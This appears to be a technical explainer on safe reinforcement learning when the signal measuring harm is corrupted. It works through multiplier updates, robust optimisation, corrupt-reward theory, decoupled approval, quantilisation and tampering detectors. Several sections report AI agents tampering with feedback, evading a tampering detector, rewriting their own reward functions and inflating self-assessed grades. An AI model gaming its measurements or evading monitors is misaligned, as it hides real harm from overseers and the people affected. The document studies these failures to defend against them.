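# Safety constraints whose measurement signal can be manipulated

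## Safety constraints and the signals that measure them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) to collect more reward. For many jobs, one number is a poor description of what the designer wants. A delivery robot should arrive quickly without running into people, and a chatbot should be useful without explaining how to poison someone. Constrained reinforcement learning, often called safe reinforcement learning, adds a second number, the cost, and a budget, which is the highest cost the designer will accept. The goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible within the budget.

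Measurements of cost can be wrong, as when a bumper sensor fails to register a light touch or a contractor leaves an accident out of the log. The true cost is the harm that actually occurs, which the designer wants to limit. The measured cost is the number that training or oversight uses in its place. The safety signal is the whole chain that produces this number, whether it consists of sensors, labels, learned models, raters or reports. Corruption is any difference between the true and measured cost, whatever the cause. A policy is feasible if it satisfies the constraint, and it can easily be feasible on the measured cost but not on the true cost.

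### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward and a cost for every action in every state. Often a discount factor shrinks the rewards and costs that come later. Write J_R(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π, J_C(π) for its expected total cost, and d for the budget. The problem is then:

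maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

*ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives robot navigation as a typical example, in which the reward grows as the robot nears its destination and each collision has a cost of 1. The paper proves that, under certain regularity conditions, its algorithm keeps the robot within the cost budget even while the robot is still learning how its surroundings behave. The proof assumes a starting set of safe policies and a known cost function. A corrupted signal violates the second assumption.

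Suppose a courier robot has two routes. The fast route has reward 10 and true cost 6, the slow route has reward 6 and true cost 2, and the average cost per trip must not exceed a budget of 4. Always taking the fast route exceeds the budget, while always taking the slow route uses only half of it. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, its average cost is 2 + 4p and its average reward is 6 + 4p. The best policy within the budget is therefore to choose each route with probability 1/2, which gives an average reward of 8 at an average cost of 4. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), also gives a two-state problem in which a randomised policy beats every deterministic one.

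### The multiplier loop

Designers usually train such a policy on reward minus λ times cost, treating the result as an ordinary reward. The Lagrange multiplier, λ, sets how heavily cost is penalized. A designer could fix λ by hand, but the policy's behavior can be very sensitive to the value chosen. In the route example, the robot takes the fast route every time when λ is 0.9 and the slow route every time when λ is 1.1. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models that take in images and instructions, rejects a fixed penalty because of this kind of sensitivity and instead adjusts λ during training.

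Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the usual rule for moving it as follows, with K a small step size:

new λ = max(0, old λ + K × (measured cost − budget)).

With K = 0.15 and λ starting at 0, cost initially carries no penalty, so the robot takes the fast route. The measured cost is 6, and λ rises by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. The fast route scores 10 − 6λ and the slow route 6 − 2λ, so the fast route scores higher until λ passes 1. The multiplier keeps rising in steps of 0.3 until it reaches 1.2, where the slow route scores 3.6 and the fast route 2.8. The robot then takes the slow route, the measured cost is 2, and λ drops back to 0.9, where the fast route scores higher again. From then on the robot alternates between the two routes, which gives the correct average cost of 4 and average reward of 8.

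Stooke and colleagues tested the rule in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals among hazards, and saw the cost oscillate or overshoot in most of the environments. They explain that the multiplier is in effect a running sum of past excesses over the budget, which engineers call integral control, and that integral control oscillates when badly tuned. Adding a term for the present excess and another for the rate at which cost is rising damped the oscillations. Every term in the improved rule is still a function of the measured cost, so the rule follows that measurement more closely but cannot correct it when it is wrong.

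Finding the right multiplier does not by itself keep a policy safe. At λ = 1 both routes score exactly 4, and so does every mixture of them, including the policy that always takes the fast route. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that the correct policy is one of many that score equally well at the correct multiplier. In the courier's case, only the continuing feedback holds the mixture at one half. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) points out that, for a fixed policy, the mathematically best multiplier is zero when the cost is below the budget and infinite when it is above. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this jump occurs even when the cost estimates are exact. Practical rules smooth the jump by taking small steps, but the direction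 of each step still depends on whether the measured cost is above or below the budget.

### What a wrong reading does

Suppose the measured cost of the fast route is 3 instead of 6, while that of the slow route is still 2. No mixture of the two now has a measured cost above 3, so λ falls every round until it reaches zero, and the robot always takes the fast route. The reward is 10 and the measured cost is 3, within the budget of 4. The algorithm has worked correctly, but the true cost is 6, which is 50% over budget.

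The result changes with the fast route's reading, as the table shows. In every row, the slow route correctly reads 2 and the loop has settled.

| Reading of the fast route | Multiplier | Share of fast trips | Reward | Measured cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 1 | 1/2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 2/3 | 8.67 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 0 | all | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1/4 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

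An engineer would learn little about problems by watching the multiplier. It rises when the reading falls from 6 to 5, and it falls to zero once the reading drops below the budget. The measured cost is no better as a warning sign, since it is at most 4 in every row.

The last row shows over-reporting. The robot loses a unit of reward and stays well inside the true budget. If every policy's measured cost is at least as high as its true cost, then any policy that meets the budget on measured cost also meets it on true cost. Over-reporting wastes reward, however, and it protects the true budget only while some policy still meets the budget on measured cost. If the measured cost is 7 for the fast route and 9 for the slow route, no policy does, and λ grows without end. The robot then settles on the fast route because its measured cost is lower, although its true cost of 6 exceeds the budget.

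So far, the same reading has both updated the multiplier and steered the policy, usually through a learned model that predicts each action's cost. The constraint can fail even if only the steering is corrupted. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a one-step example with a budget of zero. A safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and an unsafe action has reward 1 and cost 1. The cost model has no data on the harm, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both. The real costs raise the multiplier indefinitely, but it multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the penalty stays at zero and the policy keeps taking the unsafe action.

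That result is in slight tension with *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022), which reports that biased cost estimates kept its system from learning safe policies, and that using each episode's real costs to adjust the multiplier gave stable results. The two results are consistent if the cost model in the 2022 paper still ranked actions roughly correctly. Using real costs in the multiplier can compensate for a model that misjudges the size of a harm, but not for one that cannot tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

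### Where corruption comes from

Some corruption comes from outside, such as from a dirty lens, a broken sensor or an attacker who feeds in false readings. Some comes from people with an interest in the measurement, such as an operator whose contract depends on a low accident count. The rest is exploitation, which comes from the policy, or from a procedure that selects among its outputs, when training or selection favours cases in which the measured cost is too low.

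The source of an error determines what the error depends on. If the fast route's figure is 3 because snow covers a roadside sensor, the error exists before training starts and stays the same size whatever the robot does. If a depot manager halves the figure to protect a bonus, the error depends on the manager's incentives, and a different bonus might remove it. If the robot scrapes along a wall on the side where its bumper has no sensor, and training has reinforced this because those collisions were never recorded, the error depends on the robot's behaviour. An inspection before training would have found that the sensor had a good record. The error rate rose because the robot's behaviour shifted towards collisions the sensor couldn't detect.

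In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used "reward hacking" to mean behaviour that scores highly on the formal objective while defeating the designer's intent, as when a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Researchers have used cost budgets as a defence in small settings. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) assigns a cost to a simulated cleaner for covering up dirt and for ending an episode with dirt it has picked up but not delivered. A simulator can check both exactly. In a real office, each check would be another measurement that could be manipulated, and a third trick would incur no cost until someone added a check for it.

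A policy can also exploit a noisy sensor without any strategy for deceiving it, just by choosing the action with the lowest reading. Suppose two actions both have true cost 5, and the sensor's reading for each is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, so each reading is right on average. If the policy takes whichever action reads lower, the chosen action reads 4 three times in four and 6 otherwise. Its average reading is therefore 4.5, which is below the true cost.

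In real training runs, policies exploit learned cost estimates that are too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested two standard methods, including the controller of Stooke and colleagues, by comparing the learned cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low across the environments tested, so dangerous actions with high reward looked safe and the policies took them. The paper's remedy keeps a memory of unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them, which makes the estimates err towards being too high where underestimates do the most harm. The same problem can arise after training, when a system generates many answers and returns the best one that passes a filter. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time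 Scaling* (2026) studies how this selection can favour unsafe answers that the filter wrongly accepts.

### Planning for the worst the reading allows

A designer who distrusts the reading can still get a guarantee if there is a limit on how wrong the reading can be. Suppose the robot's designer has readings of 3 for the fast route and 2 for the slow route, and knows only that the true cost of a route may be up to twice its reading. The fast route might then cost as much as 6 and the slow route as much as 4. The set of all costs that fit this knowledge is called an uncertainty set, and robust optimisation picks the decision that does best when the worst member of the set is the true one. If the robot takes the fast route on a share p of its trips, the worst-case cost is 4 + 2p, which is within the budget only when p = 0. The only choice with a guarantee is therefore to take the slow route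 every time, for a reward of 6.

That is 2 less than the reward under honest measurement, and the whole loss comes from doubt about the slow route, whose reading was correct. If the designer could verify that reading, the worst-case cost would be 2 + 4p, and the coin toss, with its reward of 8, would be allowed again.

The guarantee depends on the set containing the true cost. If the measured cost of the fast route had been 2, doubling it would have given 4. The method would then have approved going fast every time, although the true cost was 6, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the error.

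According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), robust optimisation goes back to work by Soyster in 1973 and can be too cautious for practical use because it considers only the worst scenario. Distributionally robust optimisation is less cautious. Its uncertainty set contains probability distributions, often all those within some distance of the observed one, and the designer picks the decision whose average outcome under the worst of them is best.

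One common distance is total variation: the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time are 0.1 apart. To use it on the routes, suppose that the costs of 6 and 2 are averages over trips, where a clean trip costs 0 and a trip with an accident costs 10. The fast route then has accidents on 60% of trips and the slow route on 20%. If the true distribution may lie up to 0.05 from the observed one, the worst case moves five percentage points of probability from the cheapest outcome to the dearest. For small distances *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives the general formula, which in these terms reads:

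worst-case average = observed average + distance × (highest cost − lowest cost).

That adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to both routes. With honest records the robot can now take the fast route on three trips in eight, for a reward of 7.5. At a distance of 0.1 it can take the fast route on only a quarter of trips, and the reward falls to 7. At 0.2 it can take only the slow route, and above 0.2 no choice of routes meets the constraint.

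Kuhn and colleagues explain that if a fraction r of the records comes from an arbitrary other source, the distribution behind the records lies within a distance r of the true one. So a designer who believes that at most 5% of trip records are false can set the distance to 0.05. In the corrupted example, the log shows accidents on 30% of fast trips instead of 60%, a distance of 0.3. A designer who assumed 5% would calculate a worst case of 3.5 for the fast route, approve it for every trip, and exceed the budget by 2. A designer who allowed for the full 0.3 would calculate a worst case of 5 for the slow route and reject both routes.

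Total variation measures how much probability has moved but ignores how bad the outcomes are, so any bound on the average harm also needs a cap on the harm from a single outcome. If one accident could count as 1,000 units of harm, shifting 5% of the probability could add 50 units to the average. More data reduces ordinary sampling error towards zero, but it doesn't remove the error from falsified records. If someone falsifies one record in twenty, 5% of the records will still be false after a million trips.

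### What a guarantee must specify

A claim that a policy satisfies its safety constraint is of little use unless it specifies the cost being constrained. There are proofs that the multiplier loop converges to a feasible policy under assumptions that Stooke and colleagues review, but they guarantee feasibility only for the cost used in the loop. In the example, the loop converged without trouble when the fast route's measured cost was 3.

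The statement must also specify the corruption it covers. The same readings of 3 and 2 led to the slow route under the assumption that costs may be double, and to the fast route under the assumption that 5% of records may be false. Both calculations were correct, but only the first assumption was true. The limit on the error also needs to hold for the trained policy, because a limit checked beforehand on ordinary behaviour may fail once training has pushed the policy towards the sensor's blind spots.

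A safety constraint can apply on average or every time. The coin-tossing robot meets an average budget of 4 although about half of its trips cost 6. If the budget applied to each trip, the robot would always have to take the slow route, and even that would fail if the slow route's cost of 2 is an average that includes some accidents costing 10. Wachi and colleagues set out seven forms of constraint in common use. Some limit the expected total cost, some the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, and some the cost of every step or of every run. Randomising is useful under an average constraint but does not help when every step must be safe. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that in that setting, mixing in a safe action does not make an unsafe one acceptable.

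A constraint on an average can sometimes limit a probability, because the chance of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a cost function on this fact. For a run with T + 1 steps and a tolerated risk δ, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe step. Without discounting, a run's total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so if the average total cost across runs is at most zero, the chance of any unsafe step is at most δ.

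Measurement errors carry over into the guarantee that this conversion gives. If δ is 1% and the detector catches each unsafe step only half the time, a policy that satisfies the constraint on the measured cost may have an expected 0.02 unsafe steps per run, so the guarantee is 2%. That guarantee holds only if the detector catches half of the unsafe steps in the states the trained policy visits. If it catches none there, a policy can satisfy the constraint and take an unsafe step in every run.

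## A cost signal that may be false anywhere

Robust planning for the courier robot needed some limit on the error, such as a true cost no more than twice the reading. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies what a policy can achieve without such a limit. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

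Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities. Each state s also has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1 and a corruption function C_s, which turns the true reward into the reading C_s(R(s)). In the shower, C_s returns 1 whatever the true reward is, while in the kitchen it might leave the reward unchanged. The robot knows which state it is in and receives the reading, but it never observes R or C. Everitt and colleagues judge a policy by its regret, the true reward the best policy for that world would have collected minus the true reward this policy collects.

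### Two worlds with the same readings

Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if R and C can be any functions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image.

1. Take any world with true rewards R and corruption C. In the mirror world, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function flips its input before applying the old one, so that C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x).
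2. The mirror world's reading in state s is C⁻_s(1 − R(s)) = C_s(R(s)), the same as in the first world. Every policy therefore behaves identically in both, even if it learns from the readings.
3. The two true rewards at each step add up to 1. A policy that collects G over t steps in the first world collects t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the first world. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is t − m. The policy's regret is then M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world.
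5. These regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. In the world where M − m is largest, M − m is the regret of the worst possible policy, which proves the theorem.

The house robot may suspect that the shower's reading is false, but the data are equally consistent with a correct reading for the shower and a false one for baking cakes.

### The same argument for costs

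Everitt and colleagues prove the theorem for rewards, and the argument here adapts it to costs. Give each state a true cost between 0 and 1, and build the mirror world in the same way. The readings are again identical, and a policy's true costs in the two worlds over t steps add up to t, so its true cost is at least t/2 in at least one of them. Over 100 steps, no policy can guarantee staying within a budget under 50, even if every reading is zero.

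If every world is possible, the situation is worse, because in one of them every state costs 1 and every policy costs 100. The pairing matters because it works even when the designer knows that some harmless behaviour exists. Suppose that one of two rooms costs 0 per step and the other costs 1, and that the sensor reads 0 in both. A robot that spends 30 of its 100 steps in the shower and 70 in the kitchen has a true cost of 30 if the shower is the harmful room and 70 if the kitchen is. Splitting its time evenly costs 50 either way, and no other schedule has a lower worst case. A robot that knew which room was harmless could stay there and have a true cost of 0.

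Knowing that one action is harmless breaks the symmetry. Suppose the designer knows, without relying on any sensor, that sitting in the charging dock costs 0. The mirror world would give the dock a cost of 1, so the designer can rule that world out. A robot that never leaves the dock now meets any budget, including zero. With a budget of 20 over 100 steps, a robot can also spend up to 20 steps working away from the dock, because no step costs more than 1. If it stays away longer, it might exceed the budget, since every step away might really cost 1.

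This option is more useful for costs than for rewards. Knowing only that its dock has a low reward doesn't help a robot find a high one, but a robot can stay within a cost budget by doing nothing. This works only where doing nothing is harmless, which rules out stopping on a motorway, for example.

### Limiting where the corruption can be

To get their positive results, Everitt and colleagues assume that certain states are safe, meaning that their readings are correct, and that at most k of the remaining risky states are corrupt. The laboratory that built the robot might be one such safe place. (Work on online learning instead caps the total corruption over time.) Everitt and colleagues also considered assuming that the true and observed rewards never differ by much, but all their examples violate this. In the shower example, the reading is 1 and the true reward may be 0.

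The cap is not enough by itself, even in an easy environment where the robot can travel between any two states and stay wherever it likes. Good states are also plentiful in this environment. At least half the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, with matching conditions at other thresholds. One idealised agent maximises the expected reading. Another allows for false readings and uses Bayesian reasoning to maximise the expected true reward. With only two corrupt states among n risky ones, either agent can lose an average of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.99 when n is 100.

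The second agent's failure is the surprising one. After visiting every state, it settles on whichever looks best given the readings and its prior beliefs. In another world with exactly the same readings, that state has the lowest true reward, and the state with the lowest reading has the highest. Nothing the agent can observe separates the two worlds, so treating the reading as evidence instead of as a target does not help. (The result requires the agent's prior to favour a single state in this way, as almost all priors do.)

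### Readings taken from elsewhere

An ordinary reinforcement learner learns about the shower only while it is in the shower, where the sensor is broken. Everitt and colleagues call feedback decoupled when the robot can also learn about a state from outside it, for example by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower. They prove that if at most k states are corrupt, the robot can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2k states (at least three when k is 1). In the second case, the robot takes a majority vote, which is always right because at most k of the observations are false and the correct ones agree.

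The robot's average regret then falls to zero over time, but the proof's upper bound on the learning time is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps for a five-by-five grid with five possible moves. The same vote would recover true costs, leaving the designer with the ordinary constrained problem.

According to Everitt and colleagues, careful evaluations by a supervisor in the laboratory can meet the condition, and so can stories about good and bad behaviour, which a robot can hear in many places. Watching what a person does often fails to meet it, because a person's actions give information only about states the robot could soon reach. This analysis covers sensors that fail in particular places. If the supervisor wrongly believes that the shower is harmless, the robot will hear the same wrong answer in every room, and the vote will confirm it.

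### Asking about one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) applies decoupling to actions. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one, queries a supervisor about the other, and trains only on the supervisor's approval of the queried action. The paper's proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the approval of every possible query, and that this amount depends only on the state the agent has reached.

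If the agent presses a button that adds 5 to its score, the 5 goes to whatever action it happened to be asking about. Training therefore has no tendency to reinforce the button. In the version based on policy gradients, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, the expected update is

E[approval of k × g(k)] + E[added amount] × E[g(k)],

where k is the queried action and g(k) is the adjustment that makes k more likely. The second term splits into a product because the two actions are independent, and it vanishes because g(k) averages to zero over the policy's own choices. What remains is the update that the agent would have received without tampering.

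This protects the ranking of actions, but staying within a budget also depends on the level of the costs. If tampering subtracts 3 from every cost reading, an action with a true cost of 6 still looks worse than one with a true cost of 2, but its reading is only 3, so it passes a budget of 4. A known harmless action would solve this too, because the agent could also ask about that action and subtract its average reading from the others.

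The experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe in *REALab*. The simulation stores feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones. The agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

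| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, feedback out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |

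Most of the improvement came from approval alone. These agents maximise approval one step at a time, so they have no reason to cross the room to the blocks, though they still tamper when they pass close by. Decoupling then removed half or more of the remaining tampering. The 6% tampering in the last row is probably accidental, since that agent gained nothing from moving the blocks. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and it was far more reliable than a person would be.

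A monitor that detects tampering reliably can fail once its score is used in training. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But the agent trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes.

### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation limits harm without measuring it. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The method starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same position. A 0.1-quantiliser ranks these actions by expected reward and picks at random from the top tenth.

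Picking at random from the best-rewarded tenth of the base distribution makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was. The expected value of any non-negative cost therefore rises at most tenfold, even if nobody can measure that cost. If human couriers have an average true cost of 0.4 per trip, a robot that picks from their trips this way averages at most 4, which was the courier's budget. The designer still needs to know the 0.4 figure, but it describes people driving normally, with no policy trained to exploit the sensor.

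The factor of ten applies to a single decision. If the harm comes from one particular sequence of ten actions, and the robot draws each one separately from the top tenth, that sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI acknowledges that quantilisers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

Everitt and colleagues use a version that chooses one state at random from those whose readings exceed a threshold, then stays in it. In the easy environment described earlier, with at most k corrupt states out of N and the best threshold, its average regret is at most 1 − (1 − √(k/N))². If 0.1% of states are corrupt, that is about 0.06, whereas the regret of both idealised agents could be close to 1. The same counting argument applies to costs. If 50 states read 0 and at most one is corrupt, a robot that divides 100 steps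 equally among them has a true cost of at most 2, ignoring travel.

They tested this on a 25-tile grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and between one and four goal tiles worth 0.9. With four goals, standard Q-learning averaged a true reward of 0.009, while the quantiliser averaged 0.765 with the theoretically recommended threshold of 0.8. With one goal, the same quantiliser averaged only 0.049, though lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised this to 0.378. Most tiles were worth 0.1, so the grid had fewer good states than the proof requires.

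*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisation with human demonstrations on a car-driving task, a hopping robot and video pinball, each with a flawed reward. Quantilisers beat reinforcement learning on true performance in all three tasks. They were clearly better than simple imitation of the demonstrations only for the hopping robot, and only when they used the top 1%. They were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied.

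Staying close to ordinary behaviour does not help much when the ordinary behaviour is the problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, in which the flawed reward's largest error falls on an output that is already common. The base distribution has a true reward of 0.3085. A method restricted to modest departures from it reached a measured reward of 0.870 but a true reward of about 0.042. This is consistent with Taylor's bound, which limits harm to a multiple of what the base distribution already causes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) has a more favourable result. It proves that some flawed rewards can improve on present performance if optimisation stays weak enough, even though a sufficiently capable agent maximising them would cause a catastrophe.

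### Detecting tampering from several measurements

A designer might also take several measurements and look for signs that something has interfered with them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing this approach. Each has a trusted set of simple cases, in which every measurement is correct, and an untrusted set that includes fake positives, in which every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur. The trusted set serves the same purpose as Everitt's safe states. A detector has to separate real from fake positives without access to the true answers for the untrusted set.

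The simplest dataset consists of short programs that may remove a diamond from a vault, with three checks on whether it is still there. In its training data, 10% of the untrusted cases are fake positives. The second has 3,825 training stories about an AI system that has a profit target and sometimes plans to deceive its auditor; 13% are fake positives. The third concerns edits to text, and the fourth has 113,560 training examples of programs that may be wrong even if they pass their tests.

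One of the better techniques trains a small classifier on the internal activations of a language model that has been trained to predict the measurements. The classifier learns to recognise cases where the measurements disagree, which suggests that at least one was tampered with. The hope is that it will also recognise cases where the tampering succeeded completely. It did best on the stories, though it was far from perfect, and it beat simple baselines on the diamonds and the text edits. On the programs, no technique improved much on the baselines. The researchers constructed the fake positives themselves, so no detector was tested against a policy that was learning to evade it.

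Later work found tampering by language models. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks sometimes rewrote their own reward functions without being trained to do so. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that this happened less than 1% of the time, that retraining did not eliminate it, and that such a training sequence may not arise naturally. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites several reports of agents disabling checks or falsifying intermediate metrics. Agents that modify their own software pose a further problem because later versions inherit the altered code.

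Detection remains imperfect. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studies a policy that produces both biased and unbiased answers to some prompts in a way that teaches the reward model to prefer the biased ones. The paper's detector checks whether high- and low-reward answers form separate clusters. Given one prompt that triggers the bias and one that does not, it ranks them correctly 74% of the time.

### Models that grade themselves

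A model that sets its own reward can corrupt the signal completely. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that manipulation is the best policy under three conditions: a manipulating action is always available, it always produces the maximum reading of 1, and honest work produces at most some r below 1. Manipulating gains at least 1 − r over working at the current step, and working cannot make up the difference later because manipulation already earns the maximum at every future step.

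Two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and write one-sentence news summaries. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the first condition, the reward was an external score of the answer. In the second, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward was the external score. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so a difference between them shows the effect of using the model's grade as the reward.

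When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy, measured by overlap with a reference summary, stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, accuracy was about 0.20. The grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so more than half of this inflation was overconfidence that was present even when higher grades earned no reward. On film reviews, where the right answer is clear, inflation was about 0.20 with self-set rewards and close to zero or negative without them. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic, but it got about 75% of the answers right.

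The equivalent for a cost constraint is a model that reports its own harm. It can satisfy any budget by reporting zero, however much harm it has done. Leaving the report out of training would remove the direct incentive to do this, but Africa and Ting caution that a more capable model might still skew its reports if it understood that they affected whether people deployed it.

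## Planning for the worst case within a set of models

The courier's designer could put a bound on the error in each route's reading and then plan for the worst costs within that bound. The courier made one choice per trip. When a robot makes many decisions in a row, each action also affects which states come next, and the designer may be unsure about those effects as well as the costs.

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study this situation as a robust constrained Markov decision process. It has an uncertainty set of models, where a model gives the probability of every next state after every action. A policy is feasible only if it stays within the budget under every model in the set. Among the feasible policies, the designer wants the one with the highest guaranteed reward. Written for costs, the problem is:

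maximise the minimum over P of J_R(π, P), subject to the maximum over P of J_C(π, P) ≤ d,

where P ranges over the models in the set. Fairness constraints that allow for wrong group labels use the same worst-case idea, as do controllers trained against simulated attackers.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats such problems as a game in which the policy chooses the actions and an opponent chooses the probabilities. Most papers let the opponent pick the worst probabilities for each state and action separately, an assumption called rectangularity. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) points out that without some structure of this kind, even finding the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case.

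Most of this work treats the dynamics as uncertain. An early formulation, *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020), takes the cost of each state as given and varies only the transition probabilities. That covers a floor more slippery than the simulator's, or the drone in Wang and colleagues' example, which crashes because its battery runs out sooner than in training. It does not cover a bumper that fails to register collisions, because every model in the set then contains the same faulty cost, and planning for the worst of them does not protect against the fault.

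Chow, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Trading Safety Versus Performance*, treat the cost as uncertain instead. Their robots must reach a set of targets before a deadline, and fail more often when they move faster. The constrained cost is travel time, which the designer knows only to within a maximum error for each move. Chow and colleagues prove that the best policy is still the solution of a linear programme, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. Its variables are the expected numbers of times the robot takes each action in each state. Errors in the cost don't change these numbers, because the dynamics are known.

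### A margin for small errors

Suppose the true cost of every step is at most e above its reading, and that each step counts g times as much as the one before it. Whatever the policy does, the true total exceeds the measured total by at most

e + ge + g²e + … = e/(1 − g).

The true total is therefore within the budget d whenever the measured total is at most d − e/(1 − g). With g = 0.9 and e = 0.02, the margin is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, so if the true budget is 1.0, the designer should plan for 0.8. The multiplier loop needs no other change, because this is an ordinary constrained problem with a smaller budget.

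If the possible error differs between states, the designer can add each state's maximum error to its reading and keep the original budget. Chow and colleagues note that this reduces the full worst case to an ordinary problem.

The margin grows quickly as future steps count for more. At g = 0.99, the same error of 0.02 per step requires a margin of 2.0, which is twice the budget. No policy would qualify, even if every reading were zero. The designer would need sensors accurate to better than 0.01 per step to leave any budget.

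### One blind state

The calculation fails if the error is usually zero but occasionally large. Suppose the sensor is correct everywhere except in one state, where it misses a cost of 1 per step. At g = 0.9 the discount weights add up to 10, so if a policy spends 5% of its discounted time in that state, the sensor misses a total cost of 0.5. If the policy's measured total is 0.8, its true total is 1.3.

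A careful test could lead a designer to make this mistake. Suppose the engineers checked the sensor while running an older policy that spent 2% of its discounted time in the blind state. They would have found an average error of 0.02 per step, the figure used above, and the resulting margin of 0.2 would have been exactly right for that policy. But if the blind state also offers a high reward, training will push the policy towards it, as with the robot that learned to scrape along walls on the side without a sensor. If the policy spends 20% of its discounted time in the blind state, the hidden cost is 2. If it never leaves that state, the true cost is 10 and the measured cost is 0.

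A designer who knows which state is suspect can add 1 to its reading and leave the others unchanged. If the designer knows only that at most one state is blind, it helps to also cap the sum of the errors across all states and actions. Chow and colleagues call this cap an uncertainty budget, and they use it because they think it unlikely that every cost is at its worst at once. The problem remains a linear programme.

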